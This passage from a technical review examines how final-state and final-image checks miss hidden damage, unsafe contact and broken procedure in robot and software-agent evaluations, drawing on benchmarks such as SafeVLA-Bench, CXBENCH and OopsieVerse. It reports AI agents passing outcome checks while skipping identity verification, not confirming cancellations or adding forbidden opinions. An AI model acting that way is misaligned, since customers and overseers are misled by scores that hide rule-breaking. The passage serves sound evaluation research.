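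IS-Bench's agents choose whole skills, such as "place on top", so the benchmark doesn't measure how hard a robot sets something down. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does measure force. It tested 24 policies that turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements, using existing simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks. It kept the tasks and their success tests unchanged and scored the recorded runs afterwards against limits on force, tilt and movement. Contact force, for example, must not exceed 200 newtons, roughly the weight of 20 kilograms.

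In the kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of successful runs broke at least one limit, depending on the policy. Policies with higher success rates were no safer by this measure. In one group of five policies, the success rate ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of successes with a violation stayed between 45.5% and 47.5%. The policy that succeeded most often therefore had the largest number of unsafe successes.

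In the recordings, force violations were much shorter than displacements or tilts. When a run exceeded a force limit, the longest stretch above it typically lasted one control step at the tables and four in the kitchens, which is at most 200 milliseconds. Objects the robot pushed aside typically stayed out of place for 42 to 47 steps, and a held object that tilted too far stayed tilted for 24 to 57. A final image would almost never capture a force spike, but it might show a displaced object if the shift was large enough to see.

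Across 18,000 runs, 58% of failed runs broke a limit, compared with 22% of successful ones. These figures imply that about 28% of all runs broke a limit, so knowing that a run succeeded still lowered the estimated risk to 22%. Part of the difference between failed and successful runs arises because hard tasks produce more failures and more violations.

A violation here may be harmless. For example, moving a bystander object more than 5 millimetres counts as one. In one task, taking an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a limit, which suggests that the task may require the contact that the rule forbids. The simulator also computes contact only once per step, so the exact size of a force spike is partly an artefact. However, the team also found unsafe successes on a real arm, in 4 of 26 successful runs.

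### The same question without a camera

Hidden damage and weak image comparison are not problems when testing software agents that work on a database, as long as the test reads every relevant record.

*Willful Disobedience* audited τ² runs with a program called AgentPex and found broken procedures in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AgentPex uses a language model to extract explicit rules from the agent's instructions, then makes further calls to a language model to compare the recorded conversation with those rules. In one run, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to find and cancel the ones she had booked by mistake. The agent cancelled the right two, so the database was correct and the run got full marks. AgentPex found that the agent had not looked up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations, and that it had told her that her itinerary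 "now makes more sense", although the rules forbid subjective comments.

These violations differ greatly in weight. The counts below cover all the runs of the model named, including those that failed the task.

| Violation | Model | Instances | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to the customer and operating a tool in one message | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 449 | None in most cases |
| Giving an opinion | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | None in most cases |
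| Doing sums without the required calculator | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | A wrong amount, if the sum is wrong |
| Not checking that a change took effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | The customer believes in a change that failed |
| Changing an account without verifying identity | o4-mini | 7 | A stranger gains control of the account |

The first two are formalities. The last, skipping the identity check, is a serious lapse, but it leaves the final database unchanged if the caller is who they claim to be.

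The 83% figure also depends on how strictly the audit reads the rules. For the airline tasks, AgentPex extracted 68 rules on what the agent may write and 36 on the order of steps. If each of these 104 rules independently had a 0.5% chance of raising a false alarm, about 41% of flawless runs would be flagged. The 0.5% rate is hypothetical. A manual check of 13 flags found no false alarms, but 13 are too few to rule out a low error rate.

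Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *CXBENCH* with seven newer models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. In their opening example, two agents file identical disputes about a payment the customer had not authorised. The bank requires customers to confirm such a report in writing, and US rules require it to tell them this and give an address. Only one agent does so. Both disputes look the same in the database, but the other agent's customer may not know that a letter is needed.

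Of 840 runs, 582 ended in the correct state, but 466 of these (80.1%) failed the test of procedure. A single failed finding of any severity was enough to fail a run. In 329 of the 466, the failed findings came only from a language model judge. An expert who reviewed 120 runs agreed with about 95% of the judge's "fail" verdicts, but the team had used those runs to refine the judge.

One of their experiments shows how much the choice of rules matters. Normally the surrounding software submits a form once the customer has confirmed it. When the agent GPT-5.4 could submit forms itself, the share of runs that passed both tests fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Without the checks on who submits and how, the share was 18.3%, so those checks caused most of the apparent drop.

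In the dispute example, the omission happens during the run, but any loss comes weeks later, if the customer never sends the letter. That problem is not quite transient either. A final-state check can miss harm that has not happened yet as well as harm that is over.

Checking only the steps of a run can also miss errors. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes a run in which an agent charged a customer twice for a $15.50 purchase. The run passed the checks on the agent's reply, its actions and their order, but failed the check on the final state because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. The benchmark therefore requires a run to pass every check that applies to the task, so a forbidden step fails the run even if the end state is correct. *EAST* (2026), a method for testing robots by injecting faults in simulation, also judges completion and safety separately,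 partly so that an ordinary failure to finish does not count as unsafe.

### The objection that no harm was done

One possible objection, stronger in some cases than in others, is that a harm fully undone is no harm. If the floor is dry and the vase is back in its place, the argument goes, the household has lost nothing and the run should pass the check.

Wiping a stained plate after an apple has touched it does not clean the apple, which may now carry whatever was on the plate. Any contamination remains in the final state, but the wiping has removed its only visible sign. If the stain was only dry jam from that morning, the apple is fine and the robot has broken a rule without harming anyone, but the final picture looks the same. Similarly, milk left on the counter all day may have spoiled, even if the robot puts it in the refrigerator just before the last picture.

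Risk to a bystander is a harder case. When the robot's knife passes a child's face without touching it, there is no injury to undo, but the run still matters because the next one may hurt someone. If such a swing injures someone once in 200 times, 1,000 runs that include it will cause about five injuries. A tester who counts only injuries has a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 100 runs, even though the hazard was present in all of them.

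The simulated evidence is weakest on passing risks to people. Lu and colleagues list a principle about keeping sharp objects away from people, but they test it only by asking the models about risks before the models act. Their simulator does not simulate human activity, and the scenes that Fan and colleagues scored contain no people either. The figures above therefore measure mostly broken rules and hazards to objects, not how often robots put people at risk in passing.

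The objection is strongest for the vase. If the robot moves it a few centimetres and puts it back exactly, without damage, the owner has lost nothing. The final-image check correctly passes the run, and a rule like the 5-millimetre limit would raise a false alarm. Monitors that run during the task would have to allow such movements, or they would fail many harmless runs. But if the robot replaces a broken vase with an identical one, the owner has lost the original.

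As with the knife, the remaining worry about the vase is that the robot could have dropped it. How much this matters depends on the object and on why the robot moved it. Sliding a plastic vase aside to reach a shelf risks almost nothing, but lifting an heirloom to save two seconds exposes its owner to the risk of an irreparable loss, even when the robot sets it down safely.

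## Lasting damage the camera does not show

A vase that the robot moves and puts back unharmed leaves nothing to find. Hidden damage is still there when the run ends but does not appear in the camera view. In the notation for runs,

$$h(s_T) = 1, \quad \text{but } O(s_T) = O(s') \text{ for some undamaged state } s'$$

Consumption is using up something such as coffee, gas, detergent or battery charge. If $q(s)$ is the amount left in state $s$, the run uses up $q(s_0) - q(s_T)$. Only the amount beyond what the task needs is a harm. Making coffee has to use some coffee, but moving a mug should use none. A final-image check has no record of $q(s_0)$, and it can't measure $q(s_T)$ if the container is opaque. A glass jar in the frame is easier to check because the image shows whether its level is lower than in the goal image.

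### Four reasons why the picture stays clean

| Reason | Household example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The property has no visible sign | The robot rinses raw chicken, and bacteria remain in a sink that looks clean | A swab |
| The container is opaque | The robot tips out the coffee and puts the closed jar back | Lifting or weighing the jar |
| Something covers the place, or it lies outside the frame | Water runs under the refrigerator | A camera in another position |
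| The sign appears only later | The robot drops an apple and returns it to the bowl | A picture taken some days later |

Like bacteria, heat and weakened material can be invisible in the final image. A pan just off the hob can look like a cold one, and a mug that has been knocked hard may have a crack inside the handle that opens the next time someone fills it.

Even the person who cleans up can be wrong about whether contamination remains. In an observational study by the US Department of Agriculture, 60% of the participants who washed raw poultry had bacteria in the sink afterwards, and 14% still had them after cleaning it. According to Ohio State University's food-safety column *Chow Line*, the study had 300 people cook chicken thighs and make a salad in a test kitchen. Bacteria from the chicken were found in 26% of the salads made by participants who had washed it. The study observed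 people, so it gives no rate for robots, but a photograph of the rinsed sink or the finished salad would look the same with or without bacteria.

Whether a photo reveals a bruise on an apple can depend on when it is taken. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deep spectral–spatial learning for robust bruise detection and internal damage estimation*, note that in the first day after a knock the flesh often turns brown while the peel looks unchanged, so people and ordinary colour cameras have trouble finding the bruise. The team dropped steel balls on 87 Fuji apples, photographed them over 18 days of cold storage, and cut them open to measure the browning. Their camera recorded 224 narrow bands of light, from violet to near infrared. Software trained on these images found bruises with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1, a measure that counts both missed bruises and false alarms. The light from the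 apples therefore carried some information about the bruises that a colour camera doesn't record. The apples lay on a conveyor under halogen lamps, so the result doesn't show that a camera on a kitchen ceiling could do the same.

### Damage that a simulator leaves out

Researchers often test robots in simulators, which may not model damage at all. Common simulators treat objects as rigid bodies, so a simulated egg cannot crack. It looks whole in the final image however hard the gripper squeezed it, and the full final state contains no damage either.

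*ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) checks after each run for damage that the simulator does not model. Its program calculates the smallest force that would crack or deform the object in that grip, using the points where the gripper touched the object, the direction of the squeeze, the object's shape, and published measurements of its material. It then compares this force with the one the simulator recorded.

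In one simulator, ten publicly available robot models completed 48.3% of runs with the six more delicate objects, but they succeeded and left the object intact in only 13.5%. For the egg, the figures were 45.0% and 0.8%. The models' gripper commands clustered near fully open and fully closed, much the same for an egg as for a walnut. Park and colleagues trace this partly to training data that often records the gripper only as open or closed. When they retrained one model with a suitable grip for each object, its safe success rate rose from 13.9% to 25.0%, but its overall success rate fell from 70.8% to 38.9%.

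Those percentages are based on calculated damage, which the team has not yet checked against real robots. They depend on the gripper's control settings and leave out drops and impacts, so damage to a mug that fell to the floor would not count. They also don't measure how much damage would be hidden in the real world, where a camera could see that a paper cup had been crushed.

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, put damage into the simulated state directly. Every object has a health value $v$ that starts at 100 and falls as damage from force, heat or liquid accumulates:

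$$v_t = v_{t-1} - \sum_k d_k(t), \qquad d_{\text{force}}(t) = \lambda \max(\varepsilon(t) - c,\ 0)$$

Here $d_k(t)$ is the damage from source $k$ at step $t$, $\varepsilon(t)$ is the load on the object, $c$ is the load it can take without harm, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly damage builds up above $c$. A person steering the simulated robot can see these values on screen. In one example, a wine bottle fell behind furniture, out of the camera's view, and its health bar showed the damage.

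The team also tested GR00T, a robot model from Nvidia. It opened a microwave door in 92% of runs, but in only 4% without recorded damage. The team sets the limits $c$ and $\lambda$ by hand and describes the damage formulas as approximations, so the 4% depends on how delicate they made the simulated kitchen and robot.

Health values do not exist on a real robot, so when Balaji and colleagues moved to a physical arm, they counted damage they could observe, such as a toppled bottle or water on a laptop. By that count, training on the less damaging simulated demonstrations cut unsafe behaviour from 75% to 15% of trials. The count would have missed internal damage, such as a crack inside a bottle that stayed upright.

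### A pan of wax on a hotplate

Kim and colleagues used a real Franka robot arm to test how much a colour camera reveals about a danger with few visible signs. The arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax should get hot but must not exceed 72°C. One camera on the arm's wrist records colour, and another records infrared, which shows temperature.

The experiment ran as follows.

1. The team recorded 180 runs in which a person steered the arm up and down above the hotplate.
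2. They labelled each moment safe or unsafe from the infrared picture, counting it as unsafe when the average brightness of the wax passed 0.75, which corresponds to 72°C.
3. They trained one world model on the colour images alone and another on colour and infrared together.
4. Inside each world model, they trained a monitor. It estimates how close the pan will come to overheating, and takes over the arm when the estimate crosses a limit. It also learns the movement to make once it has taken over.
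5. In the test, the normal controller simply held the pan still on the hotplate, so the wax would overheat unless the monitor acted.

In 20 trials each, the monitor with both cameras lifted the pan every time, while the one with only the colour camera failed to lift it in 17 (85%).

The colour-only monitor took over at widely varying temperatures because the colour image gave little sign of when to intervene. When it did take over, the movement it had learned usually left the pan where it was. In one recorded sequence, the arm lifted the pan and the wax stayed safe, but the colour-only world model predicted overheating. The model had not reliably learned that lifting the pan prevents the burn.

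For single images from other runs, the normalised mutual information between the image and its safe or unsafe label was 0.221 for colour and 0.801 for infrared, out of a maximum of 1. The classifier behind these figures was right for 87.0% of colour images and 96.9% of infrared ones, a much smaller gap. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe images, was 62.6% for colour and 98.3% for infrared. Random guessing would score 50%.

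Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning that the observations are not enough to tell whether something is wrong now. The bacteria in the sink and the coffee missing from the jar also create estimation gaps for a colour camera.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the second experiment, the arm tips an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice, over a plate and must not spill. The team recorded 650 pouring and tilting movements, half of them with an empty bottle, and counted a spill when more than five grains were visible outside the bottle. One world model received only colour images, while another also received readings from a GelSight Mini, a touch sensor on the gripper's finger that records how its soft surface deforms.

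Both models estimated the probability of a spill from the last three frames and the next short sequence of planned movements. The team then switched off the safety monitor, had the arm tip a full bottle 50 times, and checked the estimates for the movements that caused each spill. The colour-only model had put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of these, while the model with touch had done so only once.

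Spilled rice poses a different problem from the wax. Once rice is on the plate, the colour image is nearly conclusive, with normalised information of 0.962. Before the pour, a full bottle looks the same as an empty one, but the same movement spills rice only from the full one. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap because the camera image shows the failure once it has happened, but the model cannot reliably predict it.

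Missing information explains only part of the colour-only model's result. A model that could not distinguish full bottles from empty ones, but whose estimates reflected how often each occurred, would give a pour a middling probability of spilling. Estimates below 20% for so many real spills mean that the model also underestimated the risk, an error that can be corrected without a new sensor.

### Two repairs and their price

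For the wax, the team still gave the world model only colour images but trained it to reconstruct the infrared image as well. The infrared camera was needed to make the training data, but the finished robot could do without it.

| Monitor | Images in training | Images in the test | Pan lifted, of 20 | Infrared brightness at takeover (limit 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | Colour | Colour | 3 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
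| Both cameras | Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Colour, trained with infrared | Colour and infrared | Colour | 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The third monitor lifted the pan every time, but on average it did so when the wax was further below the limit, and the temperature at which it lifted the pan varied more. Because this monitor lacks the sensor, the wax is often too cool for someone who wants it hot.

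The normalised information in the colour images did not improve, going from 0.221 before training to 0.15 after. The training seems to have taught the model how its movements affect the temperature, including that lifting helps, but not how to read the temperature from the picture. That helps a monitor that can move the arm but offers little to a final-image check, which can only judge a picture.

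For the rice, the team left the world models unchanged and adjusted how cautious the controller was. For each of the 50 recorded spills, they noted the highest spill probability the model had predicted, then set a threshold that only about 12% of the spills would have stayed under. The robot could carry out a movement only if its predicted spill probability was below the threshold, and otherwise it stopped. This method, conformal calibration, keeps the expected share of spill-causing movements that get through near 12%, provided that new runs resemble the recorded ones. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model.

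The team then ran 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one for each model.

| Model | Poured from a full bottle (a spill) | Poured from an empty bottle (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration made the two systems equally safe with a full bottle, but the colour-only system refused far more of the harmless movements (82%). If half of all bottles are full, approval from the colour-only system lowers the chance that the bottle is full from 50% to about 44%, while approval from the system with touch lowers it to about 19%. The colour-only system approved 14% of movements with a full bottle and 18% of the harmless ones, a difference of two trials out of 50, so it may not have distinguished full bottles from empty ones at all.

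### From a stream of frames to one last picture

The monitors in these experiments had more data than a final-image check does. The wax monitor carried information forward from earlier frames, and the rice model used three frames and the planned movements. If a stream of colour images was not enough to tell whether the wax was overheating, a single colour image at the end is unlikely to be enough either.

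This is an inference, because none of the monitors that Kim and colleagues tested compared a view with a goal image. The 0.221 for colour comes from single images, which is closer to the setting of a final-image check, but its classifier was trained on images labelled safe and unsafe. A check that measures only the distance to a goal image has no such training, so it may use less of the information in the picture. However, 0.221 is only a lower bound.

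Timing also limits the inference. A monitor has to act before the wax overheats, while a final-image check can use a picture taken afterwards, when some of the wax may have visibly melted. In a simulation by the same team, a vehicle looked burnt only after it had left the hot area. If the damage becomes visible before the last picture, the check can use evidence that was not available to the monitor.

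The inference mostly fails for the rice. The colour camera could not predict a spill but was very good at detecting one, so a check of the final picture would probably find rice on a plate in view. It would miss rice that the robot had spilled outside the frame before putting the opaque bottle back on the shelf. The check would then have to estimate whether the bottle was still full, and the rice experiment did not measure how well a camera can do that, because it labelled spills by visible grains.

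*PanoTac* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a test in which a robot lifted an opaque bottle that was either nearly empty or about half full of salt, a difference of around 150 grams. The robot had to pour out the salt if the bottle was half full and throw the bottle away if it was nearly empty. With only a wrist camera, it handled 55% of 20 trials correctly, about what guessing would give. With the team's touch sensor on its fingertips, it handled all 20 correctly. In informal trials with a completely full bottle, the camera-only robot sometimes succeeded, possibly because the extra weight visibly bent the gripper, which a camera could see only while the robot held the bottle.

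### What heat, touch and radar could add to the last view

By the time the camera takes the last picture, the bottle is back on the shelf and the gripper is empty, so a touch reading from that moment would not show whether the bottle is still full. To find out, a tester needs the reading from when the robot last held the bottle, or has to make the robot lift it again.

Infrared cameras and radar do not need contact, so a tester could add them to a final-image check. *OmniVLA* (2025) describes a robot arm with an infrared camera, for requests such as fetching the cold drink, and a radar whose waves pass through cardboard and clothing. *MuseVLA* (2026) uses a similar radar to find which of several closed boxes contains something. It turns each sensor's output into a picture lined up with the colour camera's view, so the radar's result appears as a bright patch on the right box. Radar would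 not work for the coffee in a metal tin, since metal reflects radio waves.

Such sensors are still uncommon. *Safe-Night VLA* (2026) calls heat sensing largely unexplored in models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. Research on touch has mostly focused on helping the robot during the task. World models that use only a camera may predict that an object vanishes or jumps somewhere else when the gripper covers it. According to *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026), adding touch made a model 33% better at keeping covered objects in its predictions. A planner using that model can better estimate where a covered mug is, but its score still depends on the goal the user gave it.

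The goal image is a further obstacle because it is a colour photograph, which doesn't record temperature or weight. An infrared picture of the final scene could not be checked against it, so the tester would have to specify the acceptable range separately, as Kim's team did with 72°C. One limit might work for a pan on a hob in every kitchen, but not for a coffee jar. A jar that is a quarter full at the end may have been a quarter full all along, and the tester could tell only by comparing its weight with one taken before the run.

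## Differences the picture shows but the score barely counts

A crack on the camera-facing side of a mug is visible in the final image, so finding it doesn't require a scale or an infrared camera. A final-image check can still pass the mug, because larger but harmless differences can outweigh the crack in the score.

### One cracked patch and a moved arm

A common way to score a picture against the goal image is the mean squared difference between their embeddings:

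$$c = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_N}{N}, \qquad d_i = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}(u_{ij}-v_{ij})^2$$

Here $d_i$ is the average squared difference in patch $i$, $u_{ij}$ is the $j$-th number in that patch's embedding, and $v_{ij}$ is the corresponding number for the goal image. Mylonas and Spyropoulos use this formula with I-JEPA, an image encoder related to V-JEPA 2. I-JEPA divides a 224 by 224 pixel picture into $N = 256$ patches and gives each patch $D = 1{,}280$ numbers, so the score is the average of 327,680 squared differences.

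Suppose a crack changes one patch, while an arm that stopped slightly to one side of its place in the goal image changes twenty patches. Suppose also that the average squared difference is 1.28 in every changed patch, a value invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and 0 elsewhere.

| End of the run | Patches changed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mug whole, arm in place | 0 | 0 |
| Mug cracked, arm in place | 1 | 0.005 |
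| Mug whole, arm displaced | 20 | 0.100 |
| Mug cracked, arm displaced | 21 | 0.105 |

The crack affects the score a twentieth as much as the displaced arm does. The threshold has to be at least 0.100 to pass a harmless run with a displaced arm, and a cracked mug then passes whenever the arm is in place. A threshold of 0.004 would catch every crack, but it would also fail every run in which the arm changes even one patch.

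A threshold of exactly 0.100 catches a crack only when the arm has already changed as many patches as the threshold allows. If the arm is equally likely to change any number of patches from 0 to 20, that happens in one cracked run out of 21. With 50 cracked mugs in 1,000 runs, the check would catch two or three of them, and the risk that a passing run contains a crack would fall from 5% to about 4.8%. If the tester loosens the threshold a little more to allow for changes in the light, the check catches none.

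In a real picture, the crack and the arm would not change each patch by the same amount. The formula squares each difference, so the crack would count as much as the arm if it shifted the numbers in its patch about 4.5 times as far as the arm shifts the numbers in its patches. With the L1 distance that V-JEPA 2-AC uses, it would have to shift them 20 times as far. But a one-pixel-wide crack running straight across a 14-by-14-pixel patch covers only 7% of it, while the arm may fill a patch completely, so the crack may well add less than a twentieth as much to the score as the arm.

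These encoders also compute each patch's embedding using information from the rest of the image, so a crack can change the embeddings around it, and a moved arm can change those of the mug. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) found that the embeddings of two patches in DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, often indicate whether the patches belong to the same object. The true ratio between the crack's effect on the score and the arm's therefore has to be measured.

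Zhai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors*, measured a similar effect by pasting artificial defects of increasing size into a picture and comparing its embedding with that of the clean picture. For both DINOv2 and SigLIP (an encoder trained on pictures with captions), the distance between the embeddings grew with the area of the defect. This fits the sum above, in which a small defect produces a small distance.

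### Scoring only the most unusual patches

Factory inspection software often starts from the same encoders but does not average over the whole picture. Zhai and colleagues trained a small network to turn a defective product's embedding into the one it would have if the product were sound. The difference between the two gives each patch a score, and the picture's score is the average of its 6 or 10 highest patch scores, depending on the test set. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a similar rule, which averages the scores of the 1% of patches that differ most from those in pictures of sound products.

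The method of Zhai and colleagues uses a frozen DINOv3 encoder, the successor to DINOv2, and one picture of a sound product per category. It reached an AUROC of 96.1% on MVTec-AD and 92.6% on VisA, two public collections of industrial defects. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of a defective product gets a higher score than a randomly chosen picture of a sound one, so guessing gives 50%. Small defects therefore leave a usable difference in the embeddings of a modern encoder.

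In the mug example, an average over the ten worst patches would be 0.128 for the crack and 1.28 for the arm, so the crack would weigh a tenth as much as the arm instead of a twentieth. If only the single worst patch counted, the two would weigh the same. The crack does not outweigh the arm under any of these rules, so a threshold loose enough to allow the arm also allows the crack. The tester would also have to keep the arm out of the comparison, for instance by having the robot withdraw it before the last picture or by leaving out the patches it covers. Inspection pictures do not have this problem because they show products without a robot in the frame.

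Locating a defect is harder than detecting that a picture contains one. *AD-DINOv3* (2025) adapts DINOv3 to mark defective pixels on products without reference pictures of them. Across its industrial test sets, it averaged a pixel-level AUROC of 94.2% but an F1 score of only 44.6%. Defective pixels are rare, so wrongly marking even a small share of the sound pixels can produce more false marks than correct ones.

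Detectors that judge patches one at a time can also miss a fault in how the parts fit together. *Flownomaly* (2026) marked essentially nothing in a picture of a cable with two wires swapped, because its method does not model how the parts of an object relate to each other. A comparison with a goal image would do better here, because it compares each patch with the one in the same place, and a blue wire where a brown one should be changes that patch. The drawback is that a cable lying a centimetre further left changes many patches too.

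### Two objects that look nearly the same

If the robot breaks the white mug and the replacement is a slightly different white mug, the last view shows a difference, but its effect on the score depends on how much weight the encoder gives it. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (Kargın, 2026) tested encoders on 1,691 photographs of 306 small bronze dwarf statues in the Polish city of Wrocław, many of them made in series that share one style. For each photograph, the test finds the other photograph with the closest embedding and counts a success if it shows the same statue. DINOv3 succeeded for 94.4% of the photographs and DINOv2 for 93.1%, without any training on the statues. I-JEPA succeeded for only 55.6%, but Kargın averaged its patch embeddings into a single embedding per photograph, which may have greatly lowered its accuracy.

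Some of these successes were narrow. In one, DINOv2 chose the right group of dwarves over two similar groups by a difference in the third decimal place. That difference is enough to rank three candidates, but a final-image check compares the final image with a single goal image and applies a threshold. Kargın also tested that situation by removing every photograph of a statue from the collection and then asking for a match. The threshold was strict enough to reject a tenth of the photographs whose statue was still in the collection.

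| Encoder | Right statue ranked first | Missing statues accepted, by closeness of best match | Missing statues accepted, by lead over second-best statue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 94.4% | 21.6% | 7.7% |
| DINOv2 | 93.1% | 38.3% | 19.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | 91.2% | 43.8% | 27.7% |

A rule based on closeness alone, the kind a final-image check uses, accepted between a fifth and almost half of the wrong statues. The rule in the last column works better but needs pictures of the other candidates. For the mug, someone would have to photograph every similar mug in the house beforehand.

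Each dwarf statue also stands in its own spot in the city, so an encoder may identify it partly from the pavement. That could help explain why DINOv2 misidentified statues from lookalike families about as often as the others (6.9% against 6.8%). In the kitchen, the replacement mug stands on the same shelf as the original would have, so the surroundings don't help tell them apart.

Cvejic, Abdal and colleagues (2026), in *NearID*, removed this help on purpose. They used image generators to paint a similar but different object into the exact background of a photograph, and compared two similarities:

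- the similarity between two pictures of the same object on different backgrounds;
- the similarity between the object and its lookalike on the same background.

Each object had up to six comparisons and counted as a success only if the first similarity was higher in all of them. DINOv2 succeeded for 20.4% of the objects and SigLIP 2 for 30.7%. In a further test, where the lookalike was the same object with one part altered, neither encoder succeeded for any object.

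In these results, changing the background often moves the embedding further than changing the object, but changing the object may still move it. A fixed kitchen camera keeps the background the same, so if the arm and the light also stay the same, a check with a strict threshold might catch a mug of a slightly different shape.

Training the encoders to detect these differences can improve their results a lot. Cvejic and colleagues kept SigLIP 2 frozen and trained only a small final part, about 3.6% of the network, on pictures of objects with their lookalikes. Success rose to 99.2% for whole objects and 35.0% for altered parts.

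*Lookalike3D* (2026), a method for finding identical and similar objects in a room, is less accurate for small and distant objects because DINOv2 divides the picture into patches too coarse for them.

The evidence is less direct for V-JEPA 2's family of video encoders. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tested clips of people who only pretend to do something, such as closing a hand without gripping the object. V-JEPA was clearly more accurate on the clips where the only clue was a missing touch, while VideoMAEv2, an encoder trained to reconstruct pixels, gained little from that clue. However, *Fovea-JEPA* (2026), a study of how well encoders recognise camera movement, reports that V-JEPA neglects some image regions that hold useful geometric information. Neither finding settles whether the distance between two still pictures would reveal a crack.

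### When the embedding leaves out whole objects

Averaging can dilute a difference only if the embedding contains it. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe an embedding that had lost the objects themselves. JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, is the family of models that includes V-JEPA 2. They built SLIM, a simulated arena seen from above, in which a disc has to push one of several small objects into a coloured zone. In the easiest of its four levels, only the disc has to reach the zone.

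Random actions change 0.37% of the picture per step on SLIM and 0.64% on PushT, a standard test with one large T-shaped block. LeWM, a compact world model, succeeds in 98% of trials on PushT but succeeded in 3 of 1,200 on SLIM. To find out why, the team trained a small network to read positions from LeWM's embedding. In a frame 512 pixels wide, its error was 163 pixels for the disc and 168 for the objects, about the same as the error from always guessing the average position (about 165).

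The team's explanation is that LeWM is trained to predict the next embedding, and when so little of the picture responds to actions, an encoder can ignore the disc and the objects with almost no penalty. Doubling the radius of the objects did not help. The disc still rarely hit them, the share of the picture that changed stayed at 0.36%, and LeWM failed in all 400 trials. With lighter objects and a larger, faster disc, 1.65% of the picture changed per step and LeWM succeeded in 53% of trials.

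The team fixed this by adding a training loss. A small extra network must predict the disc's action between two successive frames from their embeddings, which is impossible if the encoder has left out the disc. The errors fell to 8.5 pixels for the disc and 15 for the objects. When the team shuffled the actions so they no longer matched the frames, planning failed as before.

| Encoder | Success without the extra loss | Success with it |
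|---|---|---|
| LeWM's own, trained on SLIM (1,200 trials) | 0.3% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2-S, pretrained and frozen (400 trials) | 4.8% | 16.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the easiest level, where success rose to 99%. Success reached 24% and 16% at the two middle levels, which require pushing, and stayed at zero at the hardest. The pretrained encoder could not replace the repair, partly because the extra loss could then train only a thin layer on top of the encoder.

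The SLIM results show that small objects can drop out of a learned representation even when the task depends on them. They do not test damage detection, since nothing in SLIM can break. The sum over 256 patches also does not apply to LeWM, which represents each picture as a single list of 192 numbers. V-JEPA 2-AC keeps its encoder frozen while it learns from robot video, so it cannot lose objects this way during that stage, though its encoder may have given them little weight from the start.

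It is also doubtful whether the extra loss would preserve signs of damage. It rewards an encoder for keeping whatever reveals the last action, and an existing crack gives almost no information about how the arm has just moved. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) added another loss, which trains a small network to recover the measured physical state from the embeddings. Compared with the action loss alone, this raised success from 83% to 98% on PushT and from 63% to 85% on a task with a jointed arm. Such a loss could in principle train an encoder to keep cracks, but only if someone measured them and included them in the state. The measurements Liu and colleagues describe concern configuration and motion.

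### A goal score learned from successful runs

Instead of changing the encoder, an engineer can change the score. The correction that let a ball find its way through a doorway in the experiments of Mylonas and Spyropoulos is a small network, the adapter, which alters each patch embedding before the comparison with the goal. It learns from the planner's own runs:

1. The planner starts close to the goal, where the ordinary distance is a good guide, and the software records every frame and whether the run reached the goal.
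2. From each successful run, the software takes pairs of frames, an earlier one $e$ and a later one $l$.
3. Training adjusts the adapter so that the later frame has a lower cost than the earlier one by at least a margin $m$.
4. The planner then starts from further away, using the improved score, and the procedure repeats.

The loss for one pair is

$$\max\{0,\; m + c_\theta(l, g) - c_\theta(e, g)\}$$

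where $c_\theta$ is the cost after the adapter and $g$ is the goal image. Besides the gain with the doorway, success in a U-shaped maze rose from 82% to 96% of 50 cases. The adapter for the doorway task also ranked positions more accurately in rooms where the wall and the door had moved. In 85.8% of pairs of positions, up from 71.9%, the one with the shorter route to the goal had the lower cost.

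The procedure doesn't need anyone to define progress, but it does need a signal that a run has succeeded. With a ball in a maze, reaching the goal is all that matters. With the mug, a signal that only detects whether a white mug is on the shelf would also mark runs in which the robot cracked the mug, and the later frames of those runs would then serve as examples of progress.

Suppose the margin is 0.05, a frame with the whole mug just above the shelf has a cost of 0.030, and the next frame shows the mug on the shelf. If the mug is still whole, the later frame has a cost of 0 and the loss is 0.020. If the robot set it down too hard and cracked it, the later frame has a cost of 0.005 and the loss is 0.025. Training can remove the extra 0.005 by making the adapter ignore the crack. The ordinary distance counted the crack slightly, but the learned score may not count it at all. If cracks mostly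 appear when the mug reaches the shelf, the adapter could even learn to treat them as a sign of progress.

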